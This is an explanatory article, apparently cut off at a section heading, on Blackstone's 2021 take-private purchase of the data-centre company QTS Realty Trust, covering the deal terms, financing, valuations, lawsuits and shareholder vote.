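# Blackstone's 2021 purchase of the data-centre company QTS Realty Trust

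## QTS, its buyers and the reasons given for the deal in June 2021

QTS Realty Trust was an American company that owned data centres, which house computer servers and provide them with power, cooling and network connections, and rented space in them to other organisations. On 7 June 2021, funds run by the investment firm Blackstone agreed to buy QTS for $78 a share in cash, or about $10 billion including debt. Blackstone (2021) named Blackstone Infrastructure Partners and Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT) as the future joint owners. The purchase closed on 31 August 2021 and took QTS private, meaning that the buyers acquired all its shares and the shares stopped trading. According to Data Center Frontier's *Blackstone to Acquire QTS in Blockbuster Data Center M&A Deal*, it was the industry's largest deal by value up to that time.

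In July 2026 Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, attributed the firm's strong results mainly to investments related to artificial intelligence, and Commercial Observer (2026) listed QTS among the sources of that growth. The people who arranged the deal in 2021 gave other reasons. Those reasons are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a data-centre landlord earns money and how much it must spend first.

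### Renting out data centres

A data-centre landlord builds a facility with a large electricity supply, cooling and backup generators, and rents the space to customers who bring their own servers. Power limits how much equipment a hall can run, so landlords measure capacity in megawatts as well as square feet.

A data-centre company spends most of the money for a site before it collects any rent. In its results for 2020, QTS (2021) reported bringing about 72 megawatts into service for roughly $605 million, or about $8.4 million a megawatt, excluding leasing commissions and any equipment for particular customers.

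QTS opened a 32-megawatt data centre at Ashburn, in Northern Virginia, around the start of 2019 and had leased nearly all of it two years later. By then it was building a second one there, of 42 megawatts. A cloud provider leased 8 megawatts of the new building before it opened, bringing the share leased to nearly a quarter. QTS was aiming for returns of 9% to 11% on projects of this kind, and its founder and chief executive, Chad Williams, told analysts in April 2021 that the return on the new lease was in the lower part of that range (QTS, *Q1 2021 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021).

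The cloud provider was a hyperscale customer, meaning a very large technology company that rents whole data centres or large parts of them. Such customers appeal to investors largely because they sign long leases and rarely default. Smaller customers take less space for shorter periods, which is called colocation. The credit-rating agency DBRS Morningstar (2021) examined ten finished QTS data centres in September 2021 and put their average lease term at only about 2.6 years, far below that of a typical warehouse. Income stayed steady because customers renewed about 88% of contracts across QTS, and large tenants preferred to expand where they already had servers.

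### QTS before the sale

Williams founded the company in 2003 by buying a single data centre in Kansas, and took it public in 2013. In its early years QTS bought and converted huge disused industrial buildings, including a semiconductor factory in Richmond, Virginia, and a newspaper plant in Chicago. In 2018, according to Data Center Frontier, it shifted to building new data centres for hyperscale customers in the largest American markets. By 2021 it had more than 7 million square feet in 28 data centres and over 1,200 customers. Its main campuses were in Atlanta, Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas and Hillsboro, Oregon, and it owned two sites in the Netherlands.

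QTS sorted its customers into three groups: hyperscale, hybrid colocation (mostly ordinary businesses) and federal agencies, according to 451 Research's *QTS focus on software over managed services*. Hyperscale was the growing group, supplying about 50% of new leasing in the first quarter of 2021, compared with roughly 40% of revenue (Sverdlik, 2021, *Blackstone's $10B Deal to Buy Data Center Giant QTS*). In 2020 the company hoped to sign one to three hyperscale leases of 5 megawatts or more and signed five, according to Inside Towers' *QTS Data Centers Expand with Customer Demand*. But the pool of such customers was small. Tag Greason, a QTS executive, told analysts that the company had about 30 in view and was working on deals with 8 to 12 of them at any one time.

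Growth of this kind was expensive. QTS (2021) published the 2021 forecasts below with its first-quarter results in April. The backlog is the yearly rent on signed leases for which customers had not yet begun to pay.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $481 million | $539 million | $602–616 million (forecast) |
| Capital spending | $348 million | $794 million | $875–975 million (forecast) |
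| Backlog of yearly rent | $93 million (year end) | $154 million (year end) | $158 million (30 June) |

QTS was planning to spend about one and a half times its revenue on building, and its net income in 2020 had been under $15 million. Signed leases already covered more than 80% of the 2021 programme, so most of it was not speculative. But QTS would have to pay for construction before it received the rent. Rent on the largest leases would also come in stages, because hyperscale and federal customers often moved in gradually and paid more as they did so. At the end of June 2021, QTS had $1.2 billion of construction in progress, including land it was preparing for use (QTS, 2021).

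QTS could not save up for this construction out of profits because it was a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns property and largely avoids corporate income tax by paying most of its taxable income to shareholders. To build, it had to borrow or sell new shares, and it did both. It relied heavily on forward sales, in which it fixed a price for new shares immediately and collected the cash when construction required it. In April 2021 it had about $493 million available under these agreements. It drew all of that in the second quarter, and over the first half of the year the number of its common shares rose 19%, from 64.6 million to 77 million.

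Issuing new shares divides a company's earnings among more shares. At the midpoint of its forecasts, QTS expected revenue to grow by 13% in 2021, but operating funds from operations per share, the measure of REIT earnings it asked investors to watch, to grow by only about 5%. Jeff Berson, the chief financial officer, acknowledged on the April call that issuing more shares would hold that figure back somewhat.

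### The buyers and perpetual capital

Blackstone bought QTS through perpetual capital vehicles, which are funds with no fixed end date, so they can hold an asset indefinitely. An ordinary private-equity or property fund raises a fixed sum and has to sell what it buys within a set number of years to return the money to investors.

One of the buyers was BREIT, an unlisted REIT that Blackstone sold largely to individual investors. It invested mostly in American commercial property that already had tenants, and its properties were worth about $49.7 billion at the end of July 2021, according to The DI Wire's *Blackstone REIT and Affiliated Funds Complete Purchase of QTS Realty Trust*. The second, Blackstone Infrastructure Partners, had initially raised $14 billion. On an investor call on 22 July 2021, published by Blackstone (2021), the firm's president, Jon Gray, said the infrastructure fund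 would take in new money every quarter and was "not forced to sell assets". By the time the deal closed, Blackstone (2021) also named a third buyer, Blackstone Property Partners, its open-ended property fund for institutions.

A company like QTS might prefer such owners because hyperscale leases come at irregular intervals and a hundred-million-dollar building may earn nothing for a year, while investors in a listed company look at the results every quarter. Sverdlik gave this as a common reason data-centre developers leave the stock market. An owner with a steady inflow of money can also pay for construction without having to sell shares at the current market price.

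It is less clear how badly QTS needed the help. Mike Forman, a managing director in Blackstone's property business, said in the firm's *Greg Blank and Mike Forman on the Explosive Demand for Data Centers* (February 2022) that QTS had "historically been capital constrained". Yet in April 2021 QTS had over $1.1 billion in available funds and described its building plan for the year as largely prefunded. It was still selective about what it built. It held 90 acres in Phoenix, with permits and a power contract, but was leaving them empty until the right customer appeared because, Williams said, "we can't allocate capital everywhere all the time." Its debt was also rated one notch below investment grade, and Berson called a lower cost of capital a core aim. Forman's description therefore seems right in the sense that QTS had to ration its projects, though it was in no danger of running out of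 cash.

The arrangement also suited Blackstone as the funds' manager. Perpetual funds pay it management fees every year, and on the July call Gray compared them to planting perennials. Blackstone was raising money quickly, with nearly $6 billion coming into BREIT alone in the second quarter, and it needed large investments to put that money into. QTS took more than $4 billion of equity at once and could take more every year. Nobody at Blackstone gave this as a reason for the purchase, but it was probably a factor.

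The word "perpetual" slightly overstates how long the money is committed. The funds have no closing date, but investors in BREIT can ask for their money back. In January 2023, after more than $5 billion of such requests, BREIT capped its payouts.

### The reasons given on 7 June 2021

In the announcement, Greg Blank, a senior managing director at Blackstone Infrastructure Partners, gave the buyers' main reason, which was that QTS fitted one of the firm's "highest conviction themes – data proliferation". He also said the amount of investment QTS required made it a good long-term holding for perpetual funds. Tyler Henritze, who ran American acquisitions for Blackstone's property business, cited "the rapid digitalization of data" and good buildings in desirable markets. Both made much the same argument, that people and companies were producing more data every year and needed places like QTS's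 data centres to store it.

On the selling side, Williams expected growth as hyperscale customers and ordinary businesses used QTS's buildings for their "digital transformation initiatives". Philip Trahanas, the board's lead director, stressed that shareholders would receive immediate and certain value. In a sheet for staff, customers and shareholders, QTS also promised "consistent access to capital".

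The announcement, the QTS sheet and Blackstone's August statement on closing the deal do not mention artificial intelligence. On the July investor call, Gray placed the purchase under "digital infrastructure", a theme he listed alongside logistics, housing and the recovery of travel after Covid, and AI did not come up. Even in February 2022, in a long interview about why demand for data centres was so strong, Blank and Forman talked about cloud storage, the growth of data and renewable power, but not AI.

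These public statements are a limited guide to what Blackstone thought. "Data proliferation" is broad enough to include training AI models, and the firm may have discussed the subject in private. Still, if Blackstone saw AI as a main reason to spend $10 billion, it had several good occasions to say so.

QTS's managers did not describe it as an AI business at the time. When an analyst asked in April 2021 what new customers were using the space for, Brent Bensten, a QTS executive, said the work was "pretty typical to what we've seen in the past", with companies digitising their operations and moving servers out of buildings they owned. His answer covered business customers, not what the cloud companies were running in the much larger halls they rented.

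### What analysts made of it

In June 2021, outside analysts discussed the purchase as a property and financing deal. Nick Del Deo of the research firm MoffettNathanson told Nareit (2021), the REIT trade association, that enthusiasm for data centres "has never been higher, particularly among private investors", and that QTS seemed to have waited for an appealing moment to sell. He did not expect the deal to change the industry, because QTS would remain a separate business. Alan Howard of the research firm Omdia thought it would help QTS manage its debt. Jabez Tan, head of research at Structure Research, thought going private looked like a hedge. Many shares that had boomed during the pandemic had already fallen sharply that year, and QTS's might have followed.

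Blackstone already held a majority interest in eight fully let hyperscale data centres in Northern Virginia and had recently bought a $150 million stake in 21Vianet, a Chinese operator. Other large investors, including KKR and Brookfield, were also investing in the industry. Structure Research ranked QTS only seventh among providers in the Americas, with 3% of the market.

Competition was affecting prices. DBRS Morningstar said several years of heavy building had contributed to an overall decline in rents. It cited an estimate by the property firm CBRE that another 458 megawatts were under construction in the main American markets, 61% of it in Northern Virginia, although tenants had already signed for more than half of the total. QTS had noticed the pressure too, and its managers said in April that deals with new hyperscale customers tended to earn returns near the bottom of the target range.

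Structure Research expected the data-centre market to grow over the next five years by 15% a year in Asia and 13% in Europe, but by less than 7% in North America, where QTS had nearly all its buildings. Tan thought QTS was poorly placed to benefit from the hyperscale demand then reaching Europe and Asia, and Sverdlik suggested that Blackstone could supply the capital to pursue it. Williams had sounded in no hurry about Europe in April, though Blank mentioned international expansion in the 2022 interview. In the same interview, Forman predicted double-digit growth in demand over the next decade both in the United States and overseas, a far more hopeful view of the home market than Structure Research's.

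## The merger terms and what the $10 billion consisted of

The cash price of $78.00 a share was 21% above the close of $64.49 on Friday 4 June 2021, the last trading day before the announcement, and 24% above the average price over the previous 90 days. In total, the premium over Friday's close came to about $1.25 billion.

### Two mergers

QTS held almost all its property through a partnership, QualityTech LP. In September 2020, QTS owned about 90.6% of QualityTech, according to QTS Realty Trust (2021), and Williams owned most of the rest. Each partnership unit was a share in QualityTech that its holder could exchange for cash or QTS stock. If the buyers had bought only the listed shares, outside partners would still have owned part of the business that held the buildings.

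The contract therefore provided for two mergers, which QTS Realty Trust's *Current Report* (2021) summarised on the day of signing. First, a new Blackstone company would merge into QualityTech, and the outside partners could take cash or keep their units. Immediately afterwards, QTS would merge into a second new Blackstone company and cease to exist. Investors were to receive the following:

| Holding | Terms |
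|---|---|
| Common stock, Class A and Class B | $78.00 in cash |
| Series A preferred stock (7.125% dividend) | $25.00 in cash plus any unpaid dividends |
| Series B preferred stock (6.50% dividend, convertible into common stock) | One preferred unit in the surviving company, on materially the same terms |
| Partnership units | $78.00 in cash, or keep the unit |
| Staff share options | The amount by which $78.00 exceeded the option's exercise price |

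Preferred stock pays a set dividend and ranks ahead of common stock. The Series A holders were bought out at the redemption price. The Series B holders could stay invested, but in a security that no longer traded on an exchange. QTS had to give Series B holders at least 20 business days' notice before closing. Such notices usually give holders time to convert into common stock and take the common price instead.

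### From $78 a share to $10 billion

The announced $10 billion was an enterprise value, meaning the value of a company's shares plus its net debt and preferred stock. The announcement did not break it down. QTS Realty Trust's *Current Report* of 18 August 2021, which added detail to the company's shareholder documents, gave most of the components. It included the figures used by Morgan Stanley, one of the company's two financial advisers.

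Morgan Stanley counted 92,381,915 fully diluted shares, including those QTS would have to issue to holders of options and similar rights. At $78 each, they come to $7.21 billion. Net debt and Series A preferred stock at the end of March added $1.50 billion, for a total of $8.71 billion. That is about $1.3 billion less than the announced $10 billion.

Part of the difference arises because the $10 billion included estimated transaction costs and the capital spending QTS expected before closing, according to a footnote to the announcement, which QTS filed separately in QTS Realty Trust's *Current Report* (2021). Spread evenly over the year, QTS's planned 2021 capital spending of $875–975 million would have come to roughly $365–405 million between the end of March and the actual closing on 31 August. But in June the two sides had said only that they expected to close in the second half of the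 year. If they had allowed for a closing at the end of December, the figure would have been about $655–730 million.

That leaves between $560 million and $930 million. Fees to bankers, lawyers and lenders would have taken some of it, and repaying debt early can also be expensive. Since "approximately $10 billion" is a round number, the true total may have been a little lower. Even so, a few hundred million dollars probably remain unexplained.

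Morgan Stanley's share count probably already included the Series B stock, so adding it separately would count it twice, even though the bank's deduction for debt and preferred stock lists only Series A. QTS had 77 million common shares at the end of June, and outside partners held about 6.7 million units. Together these fall more than 8 million short of Morgan Stanley's total. Staff awards would fill some of that gap, and the rest is most likely Series B stock counted as if its holders had converted it.

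Press reports at the time divided the total differently. GlobeSt (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the deal at about $6.7 billion before debt, and Data Center Frontier described the remaining $3.3 billion as QTS's debt. At $78 a share, $6.7 billion would buy about 86 million shares, so the figure may have left out the convertible stock. The $3.3 billion is harder to explain as debt. Morgan Stanley's debt figure was $1.5 billion, which counted cash from QTS's forward share sales as already received. Without that cash, it would still have been only about $2 billion.

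In its *2021 Annual Report* (2022), BREIT put its share of the purchase price at $3 billion and its ownership at 35.7%. A 35.7% share would be $3.1 billion of $8.7 billion, or $3.6 billion of $10 billion. The comparison is rough because BREIT rounded its figure, but it suggests that the buyers paid closer to $8.7 billion for QTS as it stood, and that the rest of the $10 billion was largely for deal costs and continued construction.

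### Who bore the risk if the deal failed

The contract had no financing condition, so the buyers had to complete the purchase even if they could not borrow the money. They could refuse on limited grounds, including a "material adverse effect" on QTS, a term defined in the contract that broadly means a serious deterioration in its business. If the conditions were met and the buyers did not close within three business days of being told that QTS was ready, QTS could end the agreement and collect $805 million.

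The buyers signed through acquisition vehicles, such as Volt Upper Holdings, which presumably had little money of their own. Blackstone Infrastructure Partners and BREIT's operating partnership therefore each guaranteed up to $402.5 million, half the fee, plus certain costs of enforcing payment.

QTS could owe a termination fee too. The contract gave QTS a 40-day go-shop period, ending on 17 July, to seek a better offer. If a bidder came forward in that time, QTS would owe a reduced fee if it accepted the bidder's offer by 27 July, or somewhat later in certain cases.

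| Reason for ending the deal | Who paid | Fee | Share of the $7.2 billion equity price | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers failed to close when required | Buyers | $805 million | 11.2% | $8.71 |
| Better offer from a go-shop bidder, accepted in time | QTS | $128 million | 1.8% | $1.39 |
| Better offer accepted later, or board withdrew its support | QTS | $220 million | 3.1% | $2.38 |

In practice, a rival would have borne the cost of QTS's fee, because it would have been buying a company that had just paid Blackstone. To match $78 a share, a bidder during the go-shop period had to value QTS at about $79.39 a share, and a bidder after it at about $80.38. Neither fee looks large enough to deter a bidder who thought QTS was worth much more than $78 a share.

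After a shareholder vote against the merger, QTS would have owed a $220 million fee only if a rival proposal had already surfaced and QTS then agreed to or completed another deal for more than half the company within 12 months.

The buyers' termination fee of $805 million was much larger, but it was also the most QTS could recover from them, apart from certain costs. QTS could not ask a court to make them complete the purchase. In purely financial terms, the buyers would have gained by paying the fee and walking away if their own estimate of QTS's value had fallen more than $8.71 a share below the price. Walking away could also have hurt the reputation of a firm whose business is buying companies. Either side could end the agreement if the purchase had not closed by 7 December. The purchase closed, and nobody paid a termination fee.

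### Williams's stake

In a separate letter signed on 7 June, Williams and his affiliates agreed to keep 5,489,898 of their 6,099,887 partnership units, or 90%. At $78 each, the units they kept were worth about $428 million. They took cash for the other 609,989, which came to about $47.6 million.

Tax was probably one reason Williams kept some of his partnership units. An owner who exchanges property for such units can usually defer tax on the gain until selling them. QTS had signed a tax protection agreement with Williams and others in October 2013, the month it went public. Such agreements typically restrict sales of certain properties that would trigger tax for the original owners, or require the company to compensate them. The June letter kept those restrictions in force for the units Williams retained and extended the protection to 1 October 2033. The partnership would also make him a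 payment under the agreement for the units he cashed out.

He also negotiated the right to exchange his retained units for units in BREIT's operating partnership if QTS dismissed him without cause after the merger, or if he resigned for what his employment contract defined as good reason. He would then own part of a large and varied property portfolio instead of a minority stake in one private company. In return, he gave up the right to treat losing the chairman's title as a good reason to resign.

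Keeping 90% gave Williams a strong reason to run QTS well for its new owners, who were relying on him and his managers to carry out the building programme. He would also share in the losses if the owners had overpaid.

But it set his interests apart from those of the selling shareholders. An extra dollar on the price would have brought him about $610,000 in cash, compared with $6.1 million if he had been selling all his units. If the buyers had borrowed against QTS to pay that extra dollar, his remaining units might have become less valuable. He also had reason to prefer a buyer who would keep him as chief executive and preserve his tax position, even if another buyer offered more. He had promised to vote for the deal, and in QTS Realty Trust's second-quarter results he described it as "a strong return for shareholders", though he was selling only a tenth of his own units.

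This makes Williams's support weak evidence that $78 a share was the most QTS could get, but it doesn't show that he accepted too low a price. The board approved the merger unanimously, and founders often keep a stake when they sell to an investment firm.

Other managers also had a financial interest in completing the deal, because it paid out their share awards early. Some performance awards granted in 2020 would pay at the maximum level unless Blackstone and QTS determined that the company's results justified less.

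### Ownership after the deal

At the end of 2021, the Blackstone funds owned QTS through a joint venture in which BREIT had invested $1.4 billion and held 35.7%. Those figures imply that the funds invested a total of about $3.9 billion. The other 64.3% belonged to Blackstone Infrastructure Partners, Blackstone Property Partners and possibly other Blackstone vehicles, but BREIT did not disclose how it was divided among them.

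BREIT's accounts allow a rough estimate of the QTS stake held by another Blackstone vehicle, which BREIT did not name. Its figures still included that stake at the end of September 2021. A filing reproduced by CapEdge shows that BREIT's data-centre assets had by then risen to $2.53 billion, from $341 million at the end of 2020. BREIT also spent about $180 million on two other data centres during 2021, possibly before the end of September. QTS therefore probably accounted for $2.0–2.2 billion of the total, $600–800 million more than BREIT's own investment.

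If the difference was the unnamed vehicle's stake, that vehicle owned about 15% to 20% of the joint venture. It was most likely Blackstone Property Partners, part of the same property business as BREIT. The infrastructure fund would then have been the largest owner, with up to about half. BREIT removed the other vehicle's stake from its accounts in the fourth quarter, after a change to the joint-venture agreement led it to conclude that it did not control that stake.

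### How the buyers paid

The largest known loan was a $3.2 billion mortgage on ten of QTS's finished data centres. DBRS Morningstar (2022) reported that the buyers combined it with $2.1 billion of their own money to buy the ten properties for $5.3 billion. The mortgage backed a set of bonds, sold to investors in slices ranging from very safe to fairly risky. According to DBRS Morningstar, this was the first time a group of data centres with many tenants had been financed this way on the public market.

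The ten properties accounted for about 60% of the $8.7 billion calculated above. The remaining amount, about $3.4 billion, covered QTS's other data centres, its land and unfinished buildings, and the value of the company as a developer.

The buyers paid nearly $27 million per megawatt of built capacity for the ten properties, more than three times what QTS had spent per megawatt on new capacity in 2020. They were paying for tenants and rent as well as buildings. When DBRS Morningstar first rated the bonds, it estimated the properties' yearly net cash flow at $270 million, about 5% of the purchase price. QTS targeted a return of 9% to 11% on new projects. An owner content with 5% on a finished building could therefore profit by having QTS build more, as long as there were enough tenants.

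The rating agency valued the properties at $3.6 billion, about a third less than the buyers paid. The mortgage was therefore about 60% of the purchase price but nearly 89% of the agency's valuation.

Counting Williams's retained units at $78, the new owners had about $4.3 billion of equity in QTS, roughly a tenth of it his. That leaves about $4.4 billion of debt and other financing out of the $8.7 billion total, or about $5.7 billion out of the full $10 billion. The mortgage provided $3.2 billion of this. The rest could have been other new loans, preferred stock or existing QTS debt that the buyers left in place.

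On either total, QTS relied far more on borrowed money than before the purchase, when net debt and Series A stock made up only about 17% of its value at the deal price. The mortgage also had a much shorter life than the funds that took it out. It ran for two years, with three one-year extensions if the properties met certain tests, so the owners would have to repay or refinance it by 2026.

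## How QTS shareholders responded, June to August 2021

QTS shares rose 21.2% on 7 June 2021, the day of the announcement, and closed at $78.15, according to TipRanks' *QTS Realty Trust to be acquired by Blackstone Group for 10B* (2021). Late that morning, RTTNews' *Shares of QTS Realty Trust, Inc. (QTS) are gaining over 20%* (2021) gave the highest price of the past year as $78.65. The record before the deal was about $72, so the shares must have reached $78.65 in the first hours of trading before falling back slightly. Sverdlik reported that they were holding steady just above $78 on Tuesday afternoon.

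After a company agrees to a cash sale, its shares usually trade slightly below the offer, because holders have to wait for their money and the sale may fail. A price well above the offer means that investors expect someone to pay more. QTS closed 15 cents above the offer, which suggests that investors were confident the sale would go through and had only a slight hope of a higher bid. A one-in-twenty chance of a rival bid at $85 would have added about 35 cents a share, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of the deal collapsing, with the shares falling back to $64.49, would have subtracted about 14 cents. Some of the 15 cents may have been for dividends that QTS was still due to pay, rather than for the chance of a higher bid.

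Analysts took much the same view. RBC Capital Markets thought QTS was unlikely to find a higher bidder, and Colby Synesael of the investment bank Cowen cut his rating from buy to hold, with a target price of $78. TipRanks reported an average analyst target of $75.50, below Blackstone's offer.

### The search for a higher bid

Between late 2019 and early 2021, QTS signed non-disclosure agreements with three possible partners, including Blackstone, and shared information and held discussions with two others, according to its 18 August filing. The three agreements included standstills, which typically stop a company that has seen confidential information from making an uninvited bid. None had a "don't ask, don't waive" clause, which would have prevented the company from asking QTS for permission to bid. The two signatories other than Blackstone could therefore have asked to compete.

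QTS had a 40-day go-shop period in which to seek a better offer. The company and its two financial advisers, Jefferies and Morgan Stanley, approached potential buyers. QTS Realty Trust (2021) announced on 20 July that none of them had made a proposal by the deadline three days earlier. After the deadline QTS could no longer look for bidders, but until the shareholder vote its board could still respond to an unsolicited offer that looked likely to be better.

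This is some evidence that $78 a share was a reasonable price. Data centres were attracting a lot of private money in 2021, and a large investor who thought QTS was worth $90 a share was free to make a higher offer.

But a go-shop is hard for a newcomer to win. Forty days is a short time to inspect 28 data centres, study the leases and raise about $10 billion, whereas Blackstone had signed its non-disclosure agreement by early 2021 at the latest. According to QTS Realty Trust's *Form 8-K* (2021) of 7 June, five large banks, including Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, were already advising Blackstone, so a rival may have had fewer lenders to approach. QTS also had to notify Blackstone before switching to another offer, which would have given Blackstone a chance to raise its own. A rival could then expect to win only if Blackstone, which knew the business better, thought the price had become too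 high. Many potential bidders would decide that a bid was not worth the expense, even if they valued QTS at a few dollars more than $78 a share.

A rival bidder also had to consider Williams, the chief executive. In a support agreement signed on 7 June, he and his affiliates promised to vote for the merger and against any competing proposal, and not to transfer their holdings. These promises lapsed if the merger agreement ended, so they could not have blocked a better offer that the board had accepted. But a bidder who wanted to keep QTS's management would have had to win over Williams after he had already negotiated his future with Blackstone.

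### Seven lawsuits

On the afternoon of 7 June, before the stock market closed, the law firm WeissLaw announced in its *SHAREHOLDER ALERT* (2021) that it was investigating QTS's directors for possible breaches of duty. The lawsuits began a month later. On 8 July, QTS filed a preliminary version of its proxy statement, the document that explains a merger to shareholders before they vote. The next day, Shiva Stein sued QTS, Williams and the nine other directors in the federal court in Manhattan, according to Justia's *Stein v. QTS Realty Trust, Inc. et al* (2021).

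By 18 August, shareholders had filed seven suits, four in New York, two in Georgia and one in Pennsylvania. QTS described the suits as substantially similar. The plaintiffs argued that the proxy statement left out information shareholders needed, and asked the courts to stop the mergers or, if they went ahead, to award damages.

All seven lawsuits were in federal courts outside Maryland, where QTS was incorporated. On the day QTS signed the merger agreement, its board changed the bylaws so that shareholders who accused directors of breaching their duties had to sue in Maryland unless QTS agreed otherwise. QTS disclosed the change that day. The new bylaw may be one reason the plaintiffs concentrated on disclosure, which federal securities law covers.

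QTS denied the allegations and said that its proxy statement complied fully with the law. It still published extra information on 18 August, eight days before the vote, to make the disclosure claims moot and avoid "nuisance and possible expense and business delays". It said that none of the new information was legally necessary.

The plaintiffs had dropped at least two of the New York suits by 7 September, a week after the deal closed. Justia's *Reisbick v. QTS Realty Trust, Inc. et al* (2021) and *Waterman v. QTS Realty Trust, Inc. et al* (2021) record voluntary dismissals. The Waterman notice was "with prejudice", so the plaintiff could not bring the same claims again. It is unclear how the other five suits ended, but they did not delay the merger.

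Suits like these follow most large American mergers and commonly end with a few more pages of disclosure and a fee for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The seven filed over this deal are therefore little evidence of whether $78 a share was too low. The added disclosure is more useful because it includes enough of the bankers' assumptions to check some of the arithmetic.

### Testing the price

Jefferies estimated QTS's value in two ways, both starting from the company's own forecasts to the end of 2025:

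| Jefferies analysis | What it valued | Yearly discount rate | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow | Cash the whole business would generate | 5.6–7.6% | $57.66–$84.77 |
| Dividend discount | Dividends shareholders would receive | 6.7–8.7% | $58.82–$77.97 |

In each case the bank added QTS's estimated value at the end of the period, then discounted all the amounts to 1 July 2021 because money received later is worth less. The $78 price was three-quarters of the way up the cash-flow range and three cents above the top of the dividend range.

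Morgan Stanley did a similar calculation using adjusted funds from operations (AFFO), a measure of a REIT's recurring cash earnings. It expected AFFO of $3.62 a share in 2025 and assumed that at the end of 2024 the shares would trade at 19 to 25 times that figure. It then discounted the result at 5.5% to 7.5% a year. The filing does not give the date to which the bank discounted in this step, but Morgan Stanley used 30 June 2021 in another of its analyses. With that date, the discounting covers three and a half years:

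| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 2025 AFFO | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| Share price at the end of 2024 | $68.78 | $79.64 | $90.50 |
| Yearly discount rate | 7.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Value on 30 June 2021 | $53.40 | $63.89 | $75.04 |

In the middle case, for example, 22 times $3.62 is $79.64, and dividing by 1.065 to the power of 3.5 gives $63.89.

Morgan Stanley then added the present value of the dividends shareholders would receive in the meantime. In the middle case, these would have had to add $14.11 a share to match Blackstone's $78 offer. That is implausible, because even if QTS had earned $3.62 a share every year from mid-2021 and paid it all out, shareholders would have received only $12.67 by the end of 2024, before discounting. In the high case, the dividends needed to add only $2.96, less than a dollar a year, and they probably would have. The offer was therefore comfortably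 above Morgan Stanley's middle valuation and probably somewhat below its highest.

The multiple affects the estimated value of a share much more than the discount rate does. At a 6.5% discount rate, moving from 19 to 25 times AFFO adds about $17. At a multiple of 22, moving from the highest discount rate to the lowest adds only about $4. Both banks chose their multiples by "professional judgment", assuming that investors would value QTS in a few years much as they valued similar companies in 2021. Investors were unusually keen on data centres that year, so the assumption was fairly generous to QTS, but the offer still compared well with the resulting estimates.

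Blackstone's price was also high compared with what buyers had paid for similar companies. From those deals, Morgan Stanley chose a range of 20 to 23 times the next year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). RBC estimated that Blackstone was paying 25 times QTS's 2021 EBITDA. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but if EBITDA grew at the 13% a year that QTS forecast for revenue, RBC's multiple would fall only to about 23.5.

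The banks' valuations depended on forecasts by QTS's managers. If those forecasts understated growth, every value the banks derived from them was too low, and neither bank's choice of multiples or discount rates would have corrected the error.

Morgan Stanley also had a conflict of interest. It had earned between $250 million and $300 million from Blackstone and its affiliates in the 24 months before 7 May 2021, mostly for financing work. It had earned between $2 million and $5 million from QTS in 30 months. The bank had therefore earned at least 50 times as much from Blackstone as from QTS, over a shorter time, and it said it might seek more work from both. This gave it a reason not to tell QTS if Blackstone's offer was too low.

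Morgan Stanley's assumptions show little sign of this conflict, though. The bank assumed that QTS's shareholders required a return of 6.5% a year, while Jefferies assumed 7.7%. A lower rate makes future earnings worth more, so any offer looks less generous. Using Jefferies's rate in the middle case above would have lowered the value of a share by about $2.50. The conflict could have affected other work, such as how hard the bank looked for other bidders during the go-shop, but that is much harder to check.

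### The vote on 26 August

Shareholders voted at an online meeting on 26 August. The merger needed a majority of all the votes that existed, not just of those cast, so staying away had the same effect as voting no. QTS Realty Trust published the results the same day:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 69,101,963 | 23,105 | 7,202 |
| Executives' merger-related pay (advisory) | 64,616,079 | 4,267,715 | 248,476 |
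| Permission to adjourn if more votes were needed | 65,190,340 | 3,917,836 | 24,094 |

Of the votes cast for or against the merger, 99.97% were in favour. Ordinary Class A shares carried about 77 million votes, and 124,481 Class B shares carried 50 votes each, adding 6.2 million. Votes in favour made up 83.1% of the 83.2 million available. Nearly all the rest belonged to shareholders who did not vote.

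Williams had promised about 6.5 million votes through his support agreement. Most came from his Class B shares, whose votes roughly matched the number of partnership units he held. Excluding his votes, shareholders cast 62.6 million of the remaining 76.7 million votes (81.6%) for the merger, which was still 99.96% of the votes cast. The merger needed about 41.6 million votes, so it would have passed even if he had voted against it.

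Shareholders did not approve every REIT merger that summer. In the week the QTS deal closed, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) reported that Equity Commonwealth had ended its agreement to merge with Monmouth Real Estate Investment Corporation because Monmouth's shareholders had not approved it.

QTS's shareholders were choosing between $78 a share and no deal. With no other bidder, a rejection would probably have sent the shares back towards the mid-$60s. The mix of shareholders had probably changed too, since anyone who owned shares on 15 July, more than five weeks after the announcement, could vote. Once a deal is public, long-term holders often sell to funds that buy only to collect the final payment and therefore want the deal approved. The result shows that shareholders overwhelmingly preferred $78 to keeping their shares, but not whether Blackstone would have paid $82.

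About 6.2% of the votes for or against the executives' pay were against it, roughly 185 times as many as were against the merger. The pay vote was only advisory, so shareholders could object to the payouts without risking their $78 a share, and almost all of those who objected must have voted for the merger. QTS's managers received the money anyway. Their 2020 performance awards tied to operating funds from operations paid out at the maximum level, according to QTS Realty Trust's *Form 8-K* (2021) of 31 August.

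### The closing on 31 August

The merger closed five days after the vote. That day, QTS asked the New York Stock Exchange to suspend trading in its shares, and all its directors left the board. QTS also repaid its main bank loans without significant penalties and set aside cash to redeem $500 million of bonds in September. The buyers evidently replaced most of its old borrowing with their own.

Common shareholders received $78 a share, and Series A preferred holders received about $25.23 a share, including unpaid dividends. Holders of the convertible Series B stock received new preferred units, and could exchange each one for $172.84 until 14 October or $167.40 after that. From July 2023 the company could force the exchange at $167.40.

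## How the purchase came to be described as an early bet on AI, 2022 to 2026

After August 2021, QTS no longer had public shareholders to report to. Outsiders learned about it mainly from Blackstone, which had good reason to praise it, and from the lenders and rating agencies that judged whether it could repay its debts. Blackstone was linking QTS to AI by the summer of 2023, and by 2025 some press accounts described the 2021 purchase itself as a bet on AI.

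### Doubts in 2022

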